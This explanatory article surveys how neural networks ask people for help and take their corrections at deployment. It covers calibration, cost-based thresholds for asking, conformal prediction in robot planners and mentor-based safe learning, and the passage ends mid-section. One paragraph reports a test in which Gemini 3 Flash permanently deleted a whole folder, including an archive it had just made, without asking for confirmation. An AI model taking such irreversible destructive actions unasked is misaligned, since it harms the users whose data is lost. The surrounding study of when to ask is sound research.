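# Human guidance for neural networks at deployment: when models ask for help, how people correct them, and how much weight the answers get

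## What human guidance at deployment is

Human guidance at deployment is input that a person gives a trained neural network about a case the network is handling now. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a grey bird with black and white wings to an app that identifies birds. The app's neural network, a classifier, assigns a probability of 0.5 to northern mockingbird, 0.4 to loggerhead shrike and 0.1 to everything else. The user cannot name the bird either, but sees that its beak is hooked and tells the app.

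Suppose the app's developers know from earlier users that people report a hooked beak 80% of the time when looking at a shrike, 10% when looking at a mockingbird, and 30% when looking at the other candidates. The app multiplies each probability by the matching rate, which gives 0.32 for the shrike, 0.05 for the mockingbird and 0.03 for the rest, and then divides by the total of 0.40. The shrike's probability is now 0.80 and the mockingbird's is 0.125. This changes the top answer without changing the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so the next user's photograph goes to the same network.

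The figures are illustrative, but *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) describes a real system of this kind for 200 bird species, in which users answer questions about colour and shape and click on parts such as the head. Other designs feed the person's input into the network itself. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties such as beak shape, then predicts the species from those properties alone. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) explains that a user can therefore replace a wrong property, which changes the prediction. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that works from a written caption of the image. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong, again with frozen weights. The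 experimenters took each added concept from the image's true class, so the gain reflects correct, well-chosen hints, and real users will sometimes give worse ones.

### What falls outside the term

Most human input reaches a network during training, before deployment. People label examples. In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled examples it is likely to learn most from, a person labels them, and the developer retrains the model on them. In preference training, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer adjusts the weights to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely. All of this input helps the network with later cases. Branson and colleagues distinguish their system by timing, since it collects feedback "at classification time instead of during learning".

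Whether a person's input is guidance or training data depends on how it is used, and the same input can be both. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) catalogues ten ways of involving people, including a button that lets users overwrite a wrong output (with Google Translate as an example) and a scheme that regularly retrains the model on labels gathered in use. A user who fixes a bad translation has guided the system on that sentence. If the developer also saves the fix and retrains the model on it, the fix becomes training data too. Otherwise, the system may well make the same mistake again.

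Tools that only advise a human decision-maker also fall outside the definition. A radiologist may look at a computer's reading of a scan before writing a report, but nothing in the report goes back to the computer to change its reading. A conversation with a chatbot does fit the definition when the user's replies change the chatbot's next answer.

### Three ways to divide the decision

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-AI teams into three basic workflows. In *assistance*, the person makes the decision after seeing the model's output, as the radiologist does. In *combination*, the person and the model each give an answer and a rule merges the two. The paper's example is a project that identified supernovae (exploding stars) by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. The bird app is also an example of combination.

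In *delegation*, each case goes to either the model or a person. Online content moderation commonly works this way: a model removes plainly prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to a moderator, who can draw on cultural context. Giving a person the whole decision on a case is called deferral. If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right on that case. For example, if the moderator is right on 85% of similar posts and the model on 70%, the post should go to the moderator.

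The workflows take very different amounts of people's time. Andersen and Maalej point out that assistance does not scale well because a person still has to make every decision. Delegation can leave most cases to the model, but it needs a way to tell in advance which cases to hand over. Many working systems combine these workflows. For example, a bird app can name the easy birds on its own, send a person a question about the hard ones, and combine the reply with its own probabilities.

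### Who starts the exchange, and what the person supplies

Either the model or a person can start the exchange. A *query* is a request for input that the model, or a rule around it, sends to a person. A *correction* is input that a person gives without being asked, because the output or some intermediate value looks wrong.

The best picture of both in everyday use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. The company sampled 500,000 occasions on which the agent finished a turn and 500,000 on which the user interrupted it, and had its own model Claude sort them by reason. The most common reasons were these:

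| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
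| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

Only some of the interruptions are guidance. Missing context, corrections and changed requirements make up 37% of them. A person who stops the agent because it is slow tells it very little about the task.

People give models roughly four kinds of guidance. They can give a *label*, which is the answer itself, such as "this is a shrike" or "this post breaks the rules". They can give a *fact about the input*, such as that the bird has a hooked beak, and leave the model to work out the answer. They can state a *missing requirement*, such as that a program must also run on old phones. And they can *propose an action*, as when a programmer picks one of two approaches or a remote worker suggests how a stopped robotaxi could get around an obstacle.

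The model can check some kinds of guidance more than others. A label or a fact about the input can be wrong, and the input, such as a photograph, may give the model good evidence against it. A requirement mostly expresses what the user wants, so the user is the authority on it. A proposed action falls between the two, because the user may be entitled to choose it but mistaken about what it will do.

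### Confidence and calibration

Both queries and deferrals depend on some estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. The model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its own answer being right. *Calibration* is agreement between that figure and the actual frequency of being right. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model is perfectly calibrated if

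P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a calibrated classifier names ten birds, each with 80% confidence, about eight of the names should be right. If only six are right, the classifier looks overconfident, but ten predictions are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time by chance. Researchers therefore sort many predictions into bands by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band, is the expected calibration error.

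A more accurate network can be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same set of images. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence matched its accuracy. An app that sends a query whenever confidence falls below 80% would send too few queries with the newer network, and the network's output would not reveal the problem.

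Current language models vary widely in how well they judge their own chance of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The paper also stresses that its most accurate model was not its best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the two models' scores both round to 0.103.

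A model's confidence estimates can be poorly calibrated and still be of some use for ranking problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometry and then try them. The estimates averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The design favours overconfidence because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or above, and nine successes are limited evidence about how well the estimates rank problems.

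A classifier's confidence can also be well calibrated but useless for deciding when to ask for help. If 80% of the birds at a garden feeder are sparrows, a classifier that answers "sparrow, 80%" to every photograph is perfectly calibrated there, but it gives easy and hard photographs the same confidence. A system that sends queries needs confidence that is roughly right on average and differs between easy and hard cases.

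### Why a person can add anything

A person may have information that the model lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a medical system built on millions of publications and records, which lacks what a doctor has learned about a particular patient over years of care. In their notation, the model receives features *x*, and the doctor also has *z*. If the right answer depends on both, training on *x* alone cannot supply the information that *z* adds.

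*ConfidenceBench* includes questions of this sort, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Someone standing on the corner that day could answer at once. The human volunteer who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, got 28% of these questions right, about what guessing would give. A system that asks a person for help with such a question gains nothing unless that person was there.

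Hidden information also makes delegation harder, because the rule that chooses between the model and the person has no access to it. Suppose a model is right on 75% of scans with a certain appearance. On the same scans, a doctor is right for 96% of the patients she has treated for years, who are a quarter of the total, and for 60% of the others. Her average is 69%, so a rule that uses only the scan leaves every case with the model and gets 75% right. A rule that could identify her long-standing patients would give her those cases and get about 80% right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best rule based on *x* alone generally has a loss of this kind. Combining the doctor's answer with the model's avoids this difficulty, because her answer reflects some of what she knows. People also need a way to step in unasked, because the doctor can recognize a long-standing patient when the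 system has only the scan.

People can also help when they have no more information than the model, provided they make different mistakes from it. Branson and colleagues observed that untrained people are good at finding parts of an object and recognising colours but poor at remembering hundreds of species, while computers can store that much but do poorly with odd poses and clutter. People who cannot identify a bird can therefore still accurately answer "Is the bill hooked?", as the survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) points out.

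The value of human guidance depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the model's. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If they fail on the same cases, the second opinion adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both fail on only 4% of cases. If they never fail together, one of them is always right, though something must still identify which one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement when the errors are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to be right where the other is wrong. Similarly, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that for an ideal decision-maker, a second source of information never hurts, but it adds less the more it overlaps with the first.

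Actual decision-makers fall short of that ideal. *ComplLLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to find signals that a decision-maker has missed, cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so a person in the loop does not necessarily help. The potential gain comes from what the person knows, and all of it can be lost if the system uses the person's answer poorly.

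### From scribbles to typed hints

The practice is older than deep learning. Early programs for cutting an object out of a photograph let users mark seed points, draw boxes or scribble over the part they wanted. In 2010, *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* described a system that identified birds by asking users questions, as in the game of twenty questions, and used the photograph to reduce the number needed. The 2014 system was a fuller version by the same group. Computer vision cut the average time a user spent answering before the right species appeared from 76.66 to 20.53 seconds. Those times come from replaying online workers' stored answers, and they assume that users always recognise the right species when the system shows it. The group also tried the live tool on 27 people.

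Deep networks then improved so quickly that researchers left interaction out of many designs. In *Guide Me*, Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2018) noted that most deep networks for labelling images could not take human input after training. They built one that revises its labelling of an image after a user types a hint. Language models have since made typed guidance common, because whatever a user writes in a conversation becomes input for the next answer.

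Anyone building such an arrangement today has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

1. When a question is worth the person's time, and how to set that threshold from past cases.
2. Which question to ask.
3. How to test whether the system asks at the right moments, which is hardest for language models and agents.
4. How to build a model that can take a correction, whether to its output or to the properties it has recognised.
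5. How much weight the answer gets against the model's own prediction.
6. Who answers, how quickly, and how many of them the system needs.

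## Working out when a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking when it costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. The simplest version of this calculation does not model the person who would answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits it to Chow, who in 1970 considered a classifier that can decline to answer. Declining, or *rejection*, has a fixed cost, and the aim is to minimize the average cost.

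Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs *c*. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is cheaper when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, so the classifier should answer when

p > 1 − c.

If a rejection costs 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only which side of 0.8 the probability falls on matters, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. According to *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), an error must cost more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a right answer, for the rule to work.

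Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a bird classifier is overconfident only about shrikes, for example, its developers can raise the threshold for shrikes without changing it for other species.

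### The asking threshold for a failing robot

A question differs from a rejection because the person's answer may be unhelpful or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) examines this problem for a robot that has failed at a task and has a guess about the cause. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its guess, or it can first ask a person what went wrong.

The right repair costs 1. A wrong repair adds 10, because the robot has to undo it and start over, so the total is 11. A question costs 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, says something unhelpful 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own guess. If that guess is right with probability *p*, the average costs are:

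Acting: 1 × p + 11 × (1 − p) = 11 − 10p

Asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two average costs are equal when *p*, the probability of being right, is 5/8.5, or about 0.59. Below this value, called the *asking threshold*, asking has a lower average cost than acting. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its average cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because its average cost is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks.

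The threshold moves a long way with the price of the question:

| Price of a question | Asking threshold | Average cost of asking for a robot that is right 40% of the time | Its cheaper choice (acting costs 7.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 3.4 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.59 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 6 | 0.24 | 8.4 | Act |
| 10 | Never ask | 12.4 | Act |

For other costs and other people, Pathak and Krishna's formula simplifies to

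threshold = (r × W − A) / ((1 − v) × W),

where *r* is how often the person is right, *v* is how often the answer is unhelpful, *W* is the extra cost of a wrong repair and *A* is the price of a question. The cost of the right repair drops out because the robot pays it in every case. If the person is always right, the threshold is 1 − A/W, which is Chow's rule with the question as the rejection.

Even if the question is free, the threshold here can't exceed 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, because the person is right in 94% of the answers that name a cause. A robot that is right more often than that would do worse by following the person. The formula assumes that the robot always follows a definite answer. A robot that weighed the answer against its own evidence could still gain from asking.

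### Finding out how often the robot is right

Measuring *p* is hard with real failures because the true cause may be unknown. Pathak and Krishna instead created failures in a simulator, where a robot arm followed a script to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. They caused *grasp failures* by weakening the grip or making the object heavier or more slippery. They caused *detection failures* by hiding the target, removing it, calling it by a name the robot did not know or dimming the lights. For *placement failures*, they closed, filled or moved the container. They collected 2,200 failures of each type.

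They then trained small classifiers to name the cause from each sensor's data. If a classifier can do this, the data must contain the answer, unless the classifier is using a shortcut. The researchers therefore checked that accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the labels, that it stayed high with new camera angles and scene appearances, and that training and test cases came from separate simulation runs. The placement classifier's accuracy fell from 0.998 with familiar camera angles to 0.605 with new ones, because one of the causes moved the container and the classifier had learned where the container usually appeared in the image.

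The camera was enough for detection failures, with an accuracy of 0.91. For grasp failures, the best camera classifier reached only 0.55, while a classifier that used the force sensors in the wrist and gripper reached 0.99. Part of this gap arises because the simulator's images don't show the effects of grip strength, weight or friction, whereas a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy object.

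A given model may be unable to use information that is in the sensor data. Pathak and Krishna showed camera frames to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters and asked them to pick the cause of each failure from a list. On grasp failures, none of them beat the 0.40 scored by always naming the most common cause. On detection failures, two models scored 0.39 and 0.42 when they had to name a cause, against 0.31 for always naming the most common one. That is a difference of three or four cases out of 36, and both scores are far below the small classifier's 0.91. Pathak and Krishna did not test frontier models, which may do better.

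The models' answers also gave little indication of when they could not identify the failure. Some models often chose "cannot be determined", but in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, they almost stopped choosing it when the researchers moved it from the end of the list to the beginning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from choosing it for every grasp failure to choosing whichever option was second in 33 of 35 cases. Two models from Nvidia's Cosmos family kept choosing it for grasp failures regardless of its position. Stated confidence was no better as a guide. On grasp failures, Qwen always gave 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when its answer was "cannot be determined".

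Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend measuring accuracy before deployment by staging failures of each type (they used 25 per type), and measuring it again whenever the model, the environment or the costs change. Qwen was right on about 32% of grasp failures, or 8 of 25. At a price of 3 per question, the average cost is then 7.8 for acting and 5.5 for asking. With only 25 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 52%. That whole range is below the threshold of 59%, so 25 cases are enough to decide that Qwen should ask. At a price of 6, the threshold is 24%, which falls inside the range, so a builder would need more cases to decide.

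### Consulting a sensor first

A robot may be able to get the missing information without interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna gave the same six models the force data as ten lines of text. Four of them beat the 0.40 baseline on grasp failures, with scores from 0.46 to 0.54. Qwen needed both the text and the camera frames, and reached 0.51. These gains are only two to five cases out of 35, but they suggest that missing data was part of the problem.

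The third option, reading the sensors, costs 0.5, and Qwen is then right 51% of the time, so the average cost is 0.5 + 11 − 5.1, or about 6.4. Asking still has a lower average cost when a question costs 3. When a question costs 6, asking averages 8.5 and acting averages 7.8, so Qwen should read the sensors. Reading the sensors was also the best option for three other models at that question cost. A builder could reduce the average to about 1.6 by using the small force classifier for the diagnosis, given an accuracy of 0.99 and the same reading cost, although that classifier was trained on about 2,000 simulated failures with known causes.

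### What the models did with the choice

Pathak and Krishna then told the models the costs and let them choose between acting and asking. A model with 32% accuracy should ask only while the cost of asking is below about 5.3. None of the six models did this as the cost rose from 1 to 10. Qwen, Pixtral-12B and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, and InternVL3-8B asked in at least 77% of grasp-failure cases. Llama-3.2-11B asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in anywhere from 11% to 89% of cases depending on the prompt's wording, but did not respond to the cost.

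The researchers scored these choices by *regret*, the extra cost compared with a reference policy. The reference policy either always asks or always acts, whichever costs less given the model's measured accuracy. When a question cost 10, Qwen asked too often, and its regret was between 4.6 and 6.3 per grasp failure. Llama too often acted without asking, with a regret of up to 5.05 when a question cost only 1.

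The questions were still useful. The study reports results after asking for four models, which reached an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.81 with one question. That is close to the 0.80 reliability of the *simulated answerer*, the program that stood in for the person, so the models mostly repeated its answers. The answerer gave the same kind of answer however the model worded the question, and it named the cause in nearly the same words as the list of options.

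Real people's answers are less direct. When the researchers rephrased the answers as indirect observations, such as that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and Cosmos3-Nano's from 0.77 to 0.48. The other two models lost much less. If 0.54 holds for grasp failures, Qwen's average cost with a question cost of 3 becomes 3 + 1 + 10 × 0.46, or 8.6. Acting without asking has an average cost of 7.8, so asking would no longer be worthwhile. The reliability in the formula should therefore be how often the robot identifies the right cause after an answer, which depends on both the person and the model.

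### What to include in the costs

The cost of a question includes the wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a requirement and can either search for it or ask a busy person. If each period of waiting costs *w* and the person has a chance *a* of being available in each period, the wait adds *w*/*a* to the cost on average. The best policy is to search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. It can also make sense to keep searching while the question is pending, since a successful search saves the rest of the wait. For the failing robot, a wait that costs 3 would double the cost of a question to 6 and lower the threshold from 0.59 to 0.24.

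Different mistakes can also call for different thresholds. *CATWAY* (2026) gives cost-based rules for a robot that can carry out a command, ask about it or refuse it. Under the paper's costs, if the only doubt is whether a command is clear or ambiguous, the robot should carry it out when the probability of "clear" is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the doubt is whether the command is clear or unsafe, the threshold is 18/19, or about 95%. A robot that is 90% confident that a command is clear should therefore carry it out in the first case but not in the second, and it can't determine which case it is in from that score alone.

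### When a mistake cannot be undone

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash received instructions to archive a single file and then to permanently delete everything in a documents folder. The model deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation.

One response is to penalize such mistakes more heavily, as *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) does for agents that act on what they hear. In its example, the agent needs a probability of 0.85 to take a reversible action without asking, and 0.97 to take an irreversible one whose failure carries ten times the penalty. Both figures assume that the answer is always right. With the failing robot's answerer, the threshold could never go above 0.94, however large the penalty, because beyond that point the robot is more reliable than the person. If 94% is not safe enough,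 the system needs a better source of answers or a safe way to do nothing.

An action with a low average cost can also carry an unacceptable risk. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 10,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost is 1, so the rule would choose it over a question that costs 3. An agent that takes this action 10,000 times has a 63% chance of causing the loss at least once. If the loss is a person's life or the only copy of a company's records, the money saved on questions does not make up for it.

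*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets the agent proceed only if both the expected loss is low enough and the probability of serious harm is below a fixed limit. *CASEL* (2026) scores each action by its probability of failure times its consequences. It can also keep a running total, which would let a builder limit the risk of a whole task as well as of each step.

Predictions can have the same weakness as average costs. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the average of the possible futures cannot avoid an irreversible outcome. For example, if a push usually moves a cup slightly but sometimes knocks it off the table, the cup's average final position may still be on the table, so the planner needs the probability of a fall.

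A robot can get into states that it cannot reverse but a person can. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, give the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the robot enters one. This works when a person can put the object back, but if nobody can repair the damage, the robot has to ask before it acts.

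### Can the questions ever stop?

An agent that always asks before a dangerous action is as safe as the person who answers, but it saves that person no work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask whether an agent can learn enough from the answers to ask less and less often without causing a catastrophe, which they define as any harm that cannot be repaired.

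In their model, the agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. This is much more demanding than a good average, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

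The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it can learn only from the mentor. It also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations, so the paper assumes *local generalization*: what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss of safety grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

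This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose share of questions falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each by an independent coin flip, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there. Under the local generalization assumption, each wrong guess has on average about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if the constant in the assumption is 1. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. Asking more questions does not help if their share still falls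 to zero, because the worst case can have more sections.

The agent's questions can safely become rare if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a set of possible policies that has limited complexity and includes the mentor's. One standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of actions. The set of rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1. If the proof uses this measure, the situations must also not be too concentrated in places chosen to make the agent fail. If an adversary can choose the situations, the proof needs a limit on a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, and even the set of cutoff rules does not meet that limit.

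Under these conditions, the agent can use a fairly simple algorithm:

1. It keeps a weight for each possible policy, asks the mentor at random now and then, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers.
2. At each step, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor, asked because the situation was unfamiliar, chose that action, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.

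The random questions limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm when it does. For example, if the agent takes a million steps and a single number describes each situation, the proof allows about 100 departures, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. This takes about 100,000 questions, or 10% of the steps. Both percentages fall towards zero as the number of steps grows.

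Most jobs require more than avoiding catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe. The follow-up paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment where their actions have lasting effects that nobody can undo. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why such agents need help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. With a mentor and the same kinds of assumptions, the paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks a question falls to zero.

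These results do not yet give a builder a usable rule for when to ask. The number of questions depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If it takes ten instead of one, the follow-up's bound for a million steps allows questions at about 53% of them, again leaving out constants. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and the follow-up describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. In both papers the mentor answers before the agent acts, so a real system would also need a safe way to wait. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor's own decisions eventually lead to catastrophe, the agent's may too.

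Experiments suggest that recognising unfamiliar situations is a serious obstacle. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, reports tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor. Using either of two established kinds of detector for unfamiliar inputs to decide when to hand over did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Two simpler rules did best: handing over when the agent's top action had a low probability, and handing over with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. But Plaut notes that it would not protect against a wrong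 goal that does damage as soon as the agent reaches it.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can fall back on a safe action that earns nothing. The agent starts with situations close to those it trained on and cautiously tries its usual policy in less familiar ones. It stays with the safe action wherever the policy turns out badly or the situation is too unfamiliar to risk it. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero, provided that similar situations yield similar rewards and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. The method also needs a safe action, which a robot holding a slipping object may not have.

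## Setting the asking rule from data

A cost-based asking threshold depends on an accurate estimate of the model's chance of being right, and many models overestimate that chance. A builder with records of past cases can avoid this problem in two ways. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases with known right answers to set a cut-off that keeps mistakes below a chosen rate, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. *Learned deferral* also needs a record of what people decided in those cases. It hands a new case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

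### Conformal prediction

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built conformal prediction into a robot planner called KnowNo. Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The program then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question, and the model assigns each option a probability.

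The cut-off comes from past cases:

1. Collect *n* past cases and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1) times the target success rate, rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score. If exactly one option survives, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

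With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the options in a new case have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, it keeps two and asks. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, it keeps only one and acts. A stricter target leads to more questions. At 95%, *k* is 95, and if the 95th smallest score is 0.90, the cut-off drops to 0.10 and the robot asks in both cases.

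The 90% comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest past score, in which case the right option survives. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model gives low probabilities to right options, which lowers the cut-off and produces more questions.

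KnowNo then shows the surviving options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if it is missing. The robot therefore chooses wrongly or has to stop only when the right option is missing, which happens in at most 10% of cases.

This figure is an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have collected. With any one set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and calibrated a little more strictly than their target rate, so that 99% of such sets would meet the target. Labelling 400 cases took them about 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

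Tasks with several steps need another change. If the right option passes the cut-off 90% of the time at each of five steps, and the steps are independent, it passes at all five only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore gives each past task a single score, taken from the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability. A cut-off set from these scores applies the 90% target to the whole task.

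### KnowNo's experiments

Ren and colleagues first simulated a robot arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about the object, the number of objects or the position. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the 85% target than the alternatives, which included asking the language model whether it was certain.

Experiments on real robots compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passes a set level. That level was tuned in simulation so that both rules chose the right plan equally often.

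| Task and rule | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, no questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |

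KnowNo met its targets for choosing plans while asking fewer questions than the simpler rule, but it still asked very often. In the sorting task, the robot completed 74% of trials and asked for help in 92% of trials.

The choice of language model mainly affected the number of questions. Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B. The plans were still right 87% of the time on the kitchen tasks, but the share of cases with a question rose from 67% to 86%.

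### Later planners

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced the number of questions by penalizing the language model during training when a wrong action passed the cut-off along with the right one. In a simulated grid world with six possible actions, adding this penalty to the training lowered the share of steps with a question from 12.7% to 9.7% at a 95% target, and from 7.2% to 4.4% at 90%. At 96%, the share fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

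*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) adapts the method to agents that follow written directions through a building. At each point, the agent chooses where to go next or whether to stop. *ENCP* also scores each route by its worst step, but keeps more options at steps where the agent's top choice has a low probability.

They also tried asking only when the number of surviving options exceeded a limit. Without help, one agent succeeded on 71.2% of routes. A simulated helper that was always right raised this as follows:

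| The agent asks when the number of surviving options is | How often it asks | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 | 68.7% | 98.8% |

A builder can use such a limit to match the number of questions to the people available to answer them. However, the agent then sometimes acts while several options remain, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies to its success rate.

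*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists related work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones. The distinction is useful because a user can clarify an ambiguous instruction but may not be able to help with a difficult one.

### What the guarantee does not cover

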